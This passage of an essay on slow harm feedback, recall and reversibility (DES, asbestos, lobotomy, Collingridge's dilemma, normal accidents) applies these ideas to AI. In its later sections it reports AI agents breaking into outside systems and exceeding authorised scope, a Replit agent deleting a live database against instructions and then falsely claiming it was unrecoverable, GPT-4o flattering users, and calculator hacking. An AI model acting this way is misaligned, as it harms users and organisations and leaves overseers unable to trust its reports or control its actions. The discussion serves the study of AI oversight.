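From 1940 to 1971, American doctors prescribed such a drug, diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen. A doctor whose patient took it and had a healthy baby could easily credit the drug, because the doctor never saw how the pregnancy would have gone without it. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, studies in the 1950s showed that DES did not prevent miscarriage. Doctors then prescribed it less but did not stop.

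The worst of the harm appeared in the next generation. Between 1966 and 1969, eight patients aged 15 to 22 came to Massachusetts General Hospital with clear cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. The hospital had never seen this cancer in anyone so young, and it typically develops in elderly women (National Toxicology Program, *Report on Carcinogens, Fourteenth Edition*). Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, were the first to connect the cancer to the DES that the patients' mothers had taken. The FDA warned doctors the same year, but doctors in Europe continued to prescribe DES to pregnant women until 1978.

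*Diethylstilbestrol (DES) and Cancer* reports that about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters develops the cancer, some 40 times the usual risk, which implies a usual risk of about 1 in 40,000. Because the cancer is otherwise so rare, a few thousand exposed daughters would have been enough to reveal the danger if it had developed at birth. The National Cancer Institute estimates that between 5 and 10 million Americans were exposed, so there were plenty of cases to study, but investigators had to wait for the daughters to grow up. Doctors took four years to trace the injuries caused by thalidomide and thirty-one to trace those caused by DES, though both kinds were rare and striking.

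DES also increased the risk of breast cancer in the mothers who took it. Breast cancer is common, so no doctor could have recognised the extra cases among her own patients. Researchers found the increase by following large groups of women for years, and some studies suggest that the cancers took 15 to 20 years to develop.

Asbestos had a still longer lag. Inhaled fibres can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, usually several decades after exposure. The disease has few other causes, and Morone and Woodhouse list it among the few cancers that had become dramatically more common in the United States. Asbestos also causes lung cancer, but smoking causes far more of it, which made the effect of asbestos much harder to detect. A worker who fell ill might also have changed jobs several times since breathing the dust, so that neither he nor his doctor suspected asbestos.

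If harm follows exposure by many years, much of it is already unavoidable when the first cases appear. Suppose an industry exposes 100,000 new workers a year, and 1 in 1,000 of them will develop a fatal disease that takes 30 years to appear. When the first year's 100 victims fall ill, another 2,900 workers who will develop the disease have already been exposed. An immediate ban would protect only future workers. A larger trial would not shorten the wait, because watching 100,000 people for one year does not reveal what happens to any of them in the thirtieth.

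### Feedback from AI systems

Programmers who use AI to write code often work in a kind environment. If the program crashes or gives a wrong answer, they usually see it within minutes and know where the code came from. They can then fix the code themselves, so the same person can carry out all four steps.

A security flaw in the same code, however, may go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it, because the program runs and passes its tests and so appears sound to the programmer. If a model makes the same mistake for many customers, flawed programs will accumulate in the meantime, much as exposures to asbestos did.

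Feedback on bad advice can fail at the third step even when the harm is obvious. Someone who chooses a pension on a chatbot's recommendation may not learn for twenty years that it was a poor choice, and will then have trouble telling whether the advice or the market was to blame. Many people lose money on investments without AI advice, so the background rate is high. If that rate is 1 in 100 and the advice adds 1 in 1,000, investigators need 40,000 users, as in the earlier example, and must know what happened to each of them.

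Gradual dependence may never produce a reportable event. A junior doctor who relies on an AI system for diagnoses may not learn to catch its mistakes, but the harm doesn't occur on any particular day. Investigators could compare doctors who use such systems with doctors who don't, but only until nearly all doctors use them. The second step may also weaken as people rely more on AI. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that human operators become more passive and less vigilant when algorithms are in charge.

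Recent incidents show that even a distinct event can take weeks or months to come to light. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that acts through software tools, reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, in incidents dating back to April. The organisation attacked may notice first. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced a break-in that July several days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

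These delays are very short compared with the thirty-one years for DES. But a break-in happens at a definite time on a particular computer, which should make it one of the easier harms to notice and trace, so the delays are a poor guide to how long it would take to notice harm from bad advice. They also come only from incidents that somebody eventually discovered and disclosed, and any that remain unknown have longer delays.

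### Records of use

One reply is that AI systems are easier to observe than drugs ever were. A company that runs a model on its own computers can store every request and answer, with the time and model version. By contrast, nobody will ever know how many women took thalidomide, partly because doctors handed out free samples. Lenz had to rely on parents' memories. With complete records of who took the drug and when, he could have compared exposed and unexposed births without visiting anyone.

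Stored conversations are a considerable advantage when the fault is visible in them. Williams and colleagues found calculator hacking at OpenAI by examining such records, though few users would have noticed it or thought it worth reporting. Developers can also search old records for a fault they have just learned about, whereas a doctor cannot examine patients as they were ten years ago.

Logs alone are not enough for attribution, however, because they record who received which advice, but seldom whether that person followed it or what happened next. A company with a hundred million users has far more than the 40,000 that the formula requires, but it cannot calculate *e* without knowing their outcomes. Linking conversations to medical or financial records would provide this information, but it would considerably reduce users' privacy. Pharmacologists have the reverse problem with many drugs,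 because hospitals record the illness carefully but often do not know everything the patient took.

Someone also has to search the logs for the right thing. OpenAI and Anthropic were presumably better placed than anyone to examine what their own systems had done, but both took weeks or months to report it. A developer that finds a problem must then decide whom to tell, and until it tells users or governments, they don't know to protect themselves. For an open-weight model there may be no central record to search, because people run copies on their own machines.

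Even with good records, investigators may trace a harm to advice from a model that is no longer in use. If the advice is two years old, the developer will probably have replaced the model several times, and investigators will need to find out whether the current model gives the same advice. If the developer has kept the old parameters, investigators can at least put the same questions to both models.

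## Reversibility, recall and the Collingridge dilemma

Finding out that a technology does harm helps only if people can then stop further use, retrieve units already in users' hands, or undo the harm already done. "Reversible" can refer to any of these, and a technology may allow one without the others. With chlorofluorocarbons, factories could stop making the gases, and owners could hand in old refrigerators with the gas still inside, but nobody could collect what had escaped. The ozone layer is slowly recovering now that production has almost ended, though its recovery cannot undo the skin cancer deaths that occurred in the meantime.

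### Elixir sulfanilamide

A recall is the withdrawal or correction of units already in users' hands. One of the most successful medical recalls took place in the United States in 1937. Doctors were already giving patients sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as tablets and powder. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version, and its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved well in diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent. The company checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance, and made 240 gallons of it. Federal law did not require a toxicity test, and the company did not do one.

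In October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported that patients were dying. Chemists at the American Medical Association identified the solvent as the poison. By then Massengill had telegraphed its customers to ask for the product back, but had not told them why. The FDA insisted on a second telegram that warned of danger to life, and assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search. They used the company's shipping records to find druggists and doctors, and prescriptions to find patients, some of whom had left no proper name or address. One woman said she had destroyed her bottle, but an inspector found it unbroken in the alley where she had thrown it from a window.

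The inspectors recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. The remaining six gallons killed more than 100 people, many of them children. At that rate, the full 240 gallons would have killed more than 4,000, although doctors would probably have stopped prescribing the drug before that many people died.

The recall succeeded because one company had made the whole supply within a few weeks, every bottle carried the company's name, both the company and the druggists kept sales records, and most of the liquid was still on shelves. The inspectors had limited legal authority, however, because the law let the FDA seize a drug for being mislabelled but not for being dangerous. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. If Massengill had sold it as a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it.

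### Lobotomy

Stopping lobotomies was far easier than finding 240 gallons of medicine, because there was no stock to trace and any surgeon could decline to operate. But nobody could undo the operation. In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began treating mental illness by having a surgeon destroy nerve fibres in patients' frontal lobes. The American neurologist Walter Freeman took up the idea the next year, and surgeons in the United States eventually operated on roughly 40,000 people. No accepted theory explained why the operation should work. Many patients became calmer, which overcrowded hospitals welcomed, but many also lost their initiative, their emotional range or the ability to look after themselves.

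Moniz received a Nobel Prize for the operation in 1949. Its use fell quickly only after 1954, when American hospitals could give patients chlorpromazine, the first effective antipsychotic drug. The nerve fibres cut in the operation did not grow back. Chlorpromazine had the great advantage that a doctor could take a patient off it, but some patients who took such drugs for years still had involuntary movements after they stopped.

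When a harm is irreversible, what doctors learn from earlier patients protects only later ones, so slow feedback does more damage. If doctors take an extra year to recognise a harm that fades when treatment ends, their patients suffer for an extra year. With lobotomy, each year of delay left thousands more people with lifelong damage.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about the effects and are able to change the technology. He thought that these two conditions are rarely met at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but people do not know enough about its consequences to justify changing it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of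 control*).

Collingridge's example was the car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts that in 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later they could see these problems, but by then they had built suburbs, motorways and oil refineries on the assumption that almost everyone would drive.

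Collingridge called this growth of dependence entrenchment. As other technologies and habits adjust to a new technology, changing it means changing them too, so change becomes more expensive even if the technology itself stays the same. Entrenchment is also political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a widely used technology gains supporters with an interest in keeping it.

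Researchers on "responsible innovation" often cite the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that these researchers neglect most of Collingridge's proposals for dealing with it. He considered prediction hopeless and looked for ways to keep technologies changeable. His main advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can fix it soon and at low expense. Correction in this sense includes feedback as well as the ability to withdraw.

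Collingridge advised keeping several technical options available, to avoid depending on any one of them, and watching established technologies as closely as new ones, to limit entrenchment. He recommended options with low fixed costs when the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown, because less money is lost if they have to be abandoned.

Collingridge preferred many small units to a few large ones for similar reasons. A country with hundreds of small power stations can close or redesign some of them while the rest keep running. A very large station takes many years to build and needs a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure, so its owners may learn that it was a mistake only after they have spent the money. He found the same features in high-rise housing built from prefabricated parts, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Large units can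 be cheaper to run, so the flexibility of small ones can mean higher running costs.

Planners may also fail to notice that they are losing flexibility. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in electricity supply. Planners who fear a shortage build more capacity than they expect to need. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which seems to prove the planners right, so they build more again. Smaller stations and energy saving look risky throughout, because everyone judges how bad an error would be by the danger of running short.

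An expert who dominates a field can add to the problem. In the 1930s Robert Kehoe was the main authority on lead in the environment, and the threshold for safe exposure that came from his findings turned out to be wrong.

Croy objects that Collingridge's advice, which was meant to help developers act despite their ignorance, requires knowledge they don't have. Flexibility costs money, so a developer has to decide how much of it to buy. In 1908 nobody could have said what it would cost to monitor cars for air pollution, or how much damage the pollution would do. Advising people to keep as many options open as possible doesn't help either, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and what matters is whether the desirable ones remain. Croy concludes that developers should include some easily corrected options among those they pursue, but need not always prefer them.

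This is a serious objection to Collingridge's claim that people can judge flexibility without any forecast. It is less damaging to the advice, because people are seldom completely ignorant. They may not know what harm a technology will do, but they can still see that a pill will be easier to give up than a dam. Croy accepts that forecasts can be partly reliable, and notes that people in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could predict those of petrol cars.

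Genus and Stirling's own criticisms are mostly political. Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say in it, but he did not explain how to identify them or give them real influence over governments and large firms. They also think his preference for small steps is poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which may require large and rapid changes. Many small changes can add up to a large one, but in their view this only partly removes the difficulty.

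### What the ability to withdraw is worth

Economists have a way to put a price on flexibility. Suppose that a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case it brings a loss of 200 in the second period instead of a benefit, unless people withdraw it first. They learn which is true at the end of the first period. The expected values of three policies are:

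| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt it irreversibly | 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 | −1 |
| Adopt it, and withdraw it if it is dangerous | 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 19 |
| Wait one period, then adopt it only if it is safe | 0 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |

The technology is the same in every row. The ability to withdraw it is worth 20, the difference between 19 and −1. If people cannot withdraw it, they are better off waiting, even though they lose the first period's benefit.

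Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, published the argument for waiting in 1974. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it for a tract of wild land that its owner can develop now, later or never. Development is permanent, and its future benefits are uncertain. An owner who leaves the land alone for one period can choose again with better information. The extra value of doing so is

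E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

where *D* and *P* are the second-period benefits of developing and preserving the land, and E stands for the expected value. The first term is the result of choosing after the truth is out, and the second is the result of choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, because an informed owner can always make the choice that an uninformed one would have made.

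In the numerical example, using the technology in the second period without knowing whether it is safe is worth 9 − 20 = −11, and not using it is worth 0. People who have to choose before learning whether it is safe would therefore not use it. Those who choose after learning get 9 on average, so the information is worth 9. Economists call this the quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it arises only when uncertainty and irreversibility combine with a chance to learn more.

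The chance to learn more before making an irreversible choice is a reason for caution, even for people who do not dislike risk and do not expect bad news. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, gives the example of tropical rainforest, whose timber has a fairly well-known price but whose other benefits do not. The prospect of better research is a reason to fell less of the forest now, even though the research may show that the forest is worth less than people thought. It is less clear how far this result extends beyond all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than economists have generally recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to accept lower benefits in one period in exchange for higher ones in another.

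Irreversibility can also count against caution, because a cautious policy may have irreversible costs too. For example, a government that closes a fishery may leave fishers with boats that have no other use.

A more important limitation for new technologies is that the model Graham-Tomasi describes assumes the information arrives whatever people decide to do. This is reasonable for rainforest, which biologists can study without felling it. But if only use reveals whether a technology is dangerous, people who wait for one period learn nothing about the danger. Waiting is then worth 0 in the example, the same as never adopting the technology, and its advantage over irreversible adoption shrinks from 10 to 1.

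A small trial can ease the dilemma. Suppose people use a tenth as much of the technology in the first period and cannot withdraw even that amount. They gain 1 in the first period. If the technology is safe, they expand it fully and gain 10 in the second. If it is dangerous, they lose 20 instead of 200. The expected value is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8, nearly as much as they would get by waiting if they could learn whether the technology is safe without using it. This arithmetic supports Collingridge's case for small units, but only if the trial exposes the danger. A trial of a few thousand refrigerators would not have exposed the danger of chlorofluorocarbons.

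Withdrawal may also fail, because the warning comes too late or because too many people depend on the technology. If it succeeds with probability *w*, adopting the technology is worth

19 − 20 × (1 − *w*)

If *w* is one half, this equals 9, the same as the value of informative waiting. If the possible loss is 2,000 instead of 200, withdrawal has to succeed 95 per cent of the time to reach the same value. The larger the possible harm, the more people need to know about their ability to withdraw before they rely on that ability.

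The example also makes Croy's objection precise. The ability to withdraw is worth the probability of danger times the loss, here 0.1 × 200 = 20. If the probability were 1 in 1,000, that ability would be worth only 0.2, and an expensive safeguard would not pay for itself. Someone who knows neither the probability nor the loss cannot work out how much to spend.

### Nuclear waste and early lock-in

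People can become committed to a technology before it is in use, whereas Collingridge expected entrenchment to come through use. The philosopher Jan Peter Bergen gives the example of plans to bury highly radioactive waste from American power stations deep underground. He builds on van de Poel's idea that introducing a technology is a social experiment, and calls a technology reversible only if people can both stop developing and deploying it and undo its undesirable outcomes.

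In 1957 a committee of the National Research Council proposed burial as the most promising way to dispose of radioactive waste. Over the next two decades, government agencies studied burial and did little systematic work on alternatives. Early plans ran into trouble in the 1970s while waste was accumulating, so officials turned to the method they knew best. Congress committed the country to burial in 1982 and limited the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987. The Obama administration later abandoned that site. Burial remained the preferred solution, although the United States had no working site for waste from civilian reactors.

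Each decision added knowledge, rules or commitments that favoured burial, so changing course would have meant reversing many decisions at once. Bergen acknowledges that nobody can prove officials would have turned down a better method, because none was available. But he attributes the shortage of alternatives partly to the earlier commitment to burial.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency wants operators to be able to retrieve buried nuclear waste until they close the site, possibly for as long as 100 years. Retrieval becomes more difficult and expensive as they seal the containers in place and refill the tunnels, but some of the reasons for wanting it grow stronger. Scientists may need more than a century to find a way to make the waste harmless, and predictions of how well the site will contain it are less reliable the further ahead they extend.

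Bergen ranks four approaches to undoing harm by how closely they restore the earlier state. Remediation, which comes closest, removes the source of the harm and lets the surroundings recover. Reconstruction removes the source and rebuilds what it damaged. Containment leaves the source in place but shields people from it, and compensation only makes up for harm that people failed to prevent. Burial is mainly containment. Ending chlorofluorocarbon production resembles remediation, while lobotomy victims could have received only compensation.

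### Stopping an AI model

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can stop all further use almost at once without recalling anything, because users never hold a copy. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, though a few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly wrong. Users complained over the weekend, and on 28 April the company began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

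The rollback was faster than the FDA's 1937 recall, but it did not undo what users had already done on the model's encouragement. If a user had stopped taking a medicine that week because the model praised the decision, the rollback would not have alerted him to start again.

Users' dependence made a later withdrawal harder. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. It did not retire GPT-4o until February 2026. The model had been available for only 15 months when the protests began, so entrenchment can happen much faster than it did with cars. However, OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August to replace it, not because it was dangerous, and might have resisted the protests if it had found a serious fault.

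The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 affected a whole model instead of one update. A business that depends on a suspended model has to find another or do without. For a suspension to be bearable, the developer needs to be able to stop the model and the business needs to have kept an alternative ready, as Collingridge recommended. Hospitals and banks usually keep a backup for essential equipment, but a second AI model may respond differently to the same instructions and needs its own testing.

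A technology is easiest to stop before release. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No customers depended on it. This case counts against the strictest version of Collingridge's dilemma, since the developer learned of a fault while change was still easy. The GPT-4o update, which had passed its tests, fits the dilemma better.

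Developers can also pause training. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked Hugging Face the month before. A pause is useful only if people can learn something during it without further training. Waiting is worthwhile in the two-period example under the same assumption. A company that pauses also loses ground to rivals that keep training. Collingridge considered competition an obstacle to changing course, because competitors concentrate on improving the same technology and neglect alternatives.

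### Recalls of cars by software

Carmakers can fix some faults with a remote software update, but others require a mechanic. In the United States, carmakers have recalled about 67 million airbag inflators made by Takata, some of which had exploded and killed people. Mechanics had to replace each inflator by hand, and millions of cars remained unrepaired years later. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars because its Autopilot system, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the cars new software over the internet, so most owners did not have to take them in for repair.

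The following April, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating whether the new software had solved the problem. It knew of 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update and noted that drivers could easily reverse part of the remedy. A remote update removes most of the work of finding and reaching each unit, but engineers still have to find a correction that works, and they may need a long record of driving to show that it does.

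The agency can also order a recall if a carmaker refuses to issue one, and it has records of which cars are affected. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a comparable power to require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. In the United States, developers have mostly been left to decide whether to withdraw their own AI models. Before 1938, drugmakers were likewise left to decide whether to withdraw a poisonous medicine, unless it was mislabelled.

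### Open-weight models

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model. It can take down its download page, but people who have the parameters can keep running, changing and sharing them. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the parameters on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but others remained in circulation. Because this was a leak, the same could happen to any model whose parameters are stolen.

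FDA inspectors limited deaths from the elixir by recovering 234 of the 240 gallons, which worked because the missing six could not be copied. Recovering all but six copies of a model would achieve almost nothing, since anyone with one of the six could make more. There are also no sales records for tracing the copies. A developer that finds a fault can publish a corrected version, but users decide whether to adopt it, and those who want to misuse the model will keep the version that suits them.

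Publishing a model's parameters protects users from losing the model when its developer goes out of business or replaces it. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep using the exact version it tested, and researchers can study an old model after others have stopped using it. By Collingridge's standards, open-weight release preserves each user's options but prevents society from withdrawing the model.

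A developer could get some of the benefits of both by first offering a model only through its own service and publishing the parameters later. In terms of the two-period example, this is reversible adoption followed by a choice about irreversible adoption. The first stage would reveal faults that appear in ordinary use. It would reveal less about what people could do by retraining the model or removing its safeguards, because they can do this freely only once they have the parameters. The developer would have to test the effects of such changes itself.

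### Actions that outlast the model

An AI agent can send an email, transfer money, delete a file or publish private information, and the effects can continue after its developer has switched it off. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent made by Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives, although he had instructed it not to make any changes. According to the agent's messages, the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried and succeeded.

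He recovered the data from a backup that the deletion had not affected. In Bergen's terms this was reconstruction, and withdrawing the model would not have helped with it. The agent's false account also shows that people should not rely on the system that caused the damage to tell them whether they can repair it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a development database could not damage live data.

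Whether an action is reversible often depends on the systems around the agent. Deleting a file is a minor mistake if the computer keeps old versions, and a payment is easy to cancel if the bank holds it for a day. Engineers can make many actions reversible by adding backups and delays, and can require a person's approval for the rest, though these measures slow the agent down and give people more to check. Some actions can't be undone. If an agent sends confidential medical records to a stranger, the hospital can ask him to delete them, but he will still know what he has read.

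## Failures that are small and independent

People who learn by trial and error learn from failures, so they can continue only if each failure does little harm and does not cause others. If a hospital's AI agent sends one patient's records to a stranger, the hospital cannot undo the mistake, but it can change its procedures before the agent sends out the records of ten thousand patients.

The total harm from a failure depends on its severity, independence and containment. Severity is the harm that one failure does by itself. Failures are independent if one unit's failure does not make others more likely to fail. Containment is whatever stops a failure from spreading, such as a fire door or a circuit breaker.

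A technology's failures can each be mild without being independent. Suppose a city has 1,000 lifts, each with a 1 per cent chance of jamming in a given year. The average is ten jams a year, whether or not the jams are independent. If they are independent, about ten lifts will jam each year, usually on different days, and repair crews will cope. If all the lifts run the same software and jam only because of a fault in it, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that all 1,000 will jam together.

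Containment can also be put into numbers. If each failure triggers *r* more on average, one initial failure leads to a total of

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

failures, as long as *r* is below 1. The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when *r* is 0.9 and 20 when *r* is 0.95. If *r* reaches 1 or more, the chain may continue until nothing is left to fail. Power grids are vulnerable to this because a line that fails passes its load to its neighbours. In August 2003 a few failed lines in Ohio started a chain that cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

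### Two technologies with the same death toll

Suppose one technology has 100 accidents a year, each killing one person. Another has one accident every thousand years on average, but it kills 100,000. Both kill an average of 100 people a year, so they are equally dangerous if danger is measured as probability times harm.

After 30 years the first technology has had about 3,000 accidents for investigators to study. The chance that the second has had none is

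(1 − 1/1,000)³⁰ ≈ 0.97

A technology that has one accident every thousand years on average, killing 100,000 people each time, has a 97 per cent chance of running for 30 years without one. It would then look safe, and nobody would have had an accident to learn from. By the rule of three, 30 years without an accident shows only that accidents probably happen less than once every ten years. An accident every ten years would kill an average of 10,000 people a year, a hundred times the true average of 100. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand years would take about 3,000 years without an accident.

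People can also improve the first technology as they go, whereas with the second they can't learn from an accident until one has killed 100,000 people. If investigators learn enough to cut the first technology's accidents by 5 per cent a year, its annual toll falls from 100 to about 21 after 30 years. Coal power in the United States is a real example of frequent, scattered deaths that regulators reduced. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that pollution from coal power killed an estimated 23,600 people in 2004, and that tighter controls had cut the yearly toll by 44 per cent by 2010.

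The example leaves out near misses, events that could have become accidents but did not. Real technologies with rare disasters usually have many near misses, so their users may be able to learn from them before a disaster happens.

### Perrow and his critics

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have major accidents however many safeguards people add. He developed the idea after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The pumps supplying the plant's steam generators with water stopped. Backup pumps started, but their valves were closed because workers had not reopened them after maintenance. As pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. They also misread a rising water level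 as a sign of too much water in the reactor, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

Each of these faults was minor. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's conclusion that "the system caused the accident, not the operators". He blamed two features of the plant. Its parts interacted in complex ways that its designers had not planned and its operators could not see. The parts were also tightly coupled, so trouble in one reached others before anyone could intervene. Nuclear plants have both features, whereas a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but coupled loosely enough that people have time to correct mistakes.

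Extra safeguards may not help, because they add parts that can interact. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow also thought such plants need two incompatible kinds of management. Their complexity requires operators who can improvise, but their tight coupling requires strict central control because there is no time to debate.

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley replied by studying organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few accidents, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, had people check one another's work, and treated small errors as signs of larger problems. They also combined the two kinds of management. A carrier's crew follows a strict hierarchy in routine work, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop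 a landing.

This weakens Perrow's claim that nobody can manage such systems well. But carrier crews land aircraft repeatedly and see at once when something goes wrong, so they get far more practice than people who guard against an event that may never happen. Perrow could also reply that air traffic control had become simpler and less tightly coupled as it developed. In a book on disasters reviewed in Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture*, James Chiles warns that the same can-do spirit may kill people when managers cut corners to finish a prestigious project. The review also raises the question of whether anyone can make an entirely new technology safe without going through a series of catastrophes, as explosives makers and steamship operators did.

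The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the record of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the wrong alarm sound, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off for what they thought was a war. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

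Perrow's theory is hard to test. It gives no date by which an accident must happen, so a long safe period does not refute it, and when an accident occurs, critics can blame bad management. The engineer Nancy Leveson accepts much of his description of these accidents but is more confident that engineers can design systems to prevent them.

### Nuclear power and aviation

Civil nuclear power and aviation have good safety records, even though one failure in either can kill many people. This makes them hard cases for the idea that a technology stays safe only if its failures are small. Parson attributes their safety to precaution built into the equipment and the organisations that run it.

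Containment explains much of the difference in harm between the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. At Three Mile Island the containment building held, so a severe failure inside the plant did very little harm to people outside. Morone and Woodhouse report that the average resident within fifty miles received less than 1 per cent of a year's natural background radiation. Chernobyl's reactor had no full containment building, and the fire carried radioactive material across Europe.

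Nuclear engineers also rely on redundancy, or having more equipment than they need in case some of it fails. If a backup generator fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, two independent generators will both fail once in a million attempts. But suppose 5 per cent of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both. Then the pair fails about once in 20,000 attempts, or fifty times as often. Adding a third generator hardly helps if the same cause disables it too.

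At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the common cause was a tsunami. It flooded nearly all of the plant's backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Containing a failure can also do harm. Parson writes that the projected deaths from radiation round to zero, and that the evacuation killed about fifty ill and elderly people. Japanese authorities have since attributed more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the indirect effects of the disaster, including the evacuation.

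Major nuclear accidents are too rare for the industry to learn much from them. Three accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times it. Operators therefore have to study lesser events. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators mishandled the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor warned his colleagues, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who had a reactor from the same company. In 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open there, and the operators made the same mistake. After that accident, American nuclear companies set up an institute to share reports of lesser events.

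Airlines have more experience to learn from, because thousands of similar aircraft make tens of millions of flights a year. A crash kills hundreds of people at most, so the industry has been able to survive its accidents and correct their causes. Reporting rules extend this learning to much milder events. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that American aviation rules require a report when illness leaves a crew member unable to work. Similarly, the US National Institutes of Health require laboratories to report any organism that escapes containment, even if nobody came close to falling ill.

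John Downer, in *Rational Accidents*, doubts that other industries can easily copy this record. He argues that manufacturers make jetliners reliable mainly by changing their designs slowly and studying how they perform over many years of service. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer relies too much on that experience. Boeing added a system that could push the aircraft's nose down and, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), pointed to the good record of a similar system on a military tanker. But the tanker's system compared two sensors, while the airliner's relied on one. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. On the flight before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, but its crew switched off the motor involved and landed safely.

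In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died, but Downer's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* treats the accident as a bad sign, because such simple and preventable errors had become very rare in aviation.

People can borrow some of these methods without understanding how their technology works. They can report near misses, change designs slowly, keep units physically apart and limit how much harm one unit can do. A laboratory does not need to know how an organism causes disease to record that it has escaped. Redundancy is harder to borrow, because people need to know what could disable all the backups at once. Nuclear and aeronautical engineers have well-tested theories of reactor physics, airflow and metal fatigue, which help them find shared causes of failure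 and decide which near misses matter. Without such a theory, people may overlook an important report among thousands of others.

### Cheap errors and shared flaws in AI

Most mistakes by AI systems do little harm. A chatbot may give the wrong date for a battle, or a program it writes may crash on the first run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), argues that there are few settings where a handful of actions could do severe harm without someone intending it. It suggests banning AI systems from those settings, or using a "shield" to check their actions first.

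This is a reasonable case for tolerating ordinary errors, but it does not cover people who misuse a model or models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The same paper predicts that mistakes will become more harmful as AI systems act on their own. Its hypothetical example is an AI scientist that creates "mirror life", organisms built from reversed versions of the usual biological molecules, without understanding the danger. Human researchers have warned that such organisms might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants.

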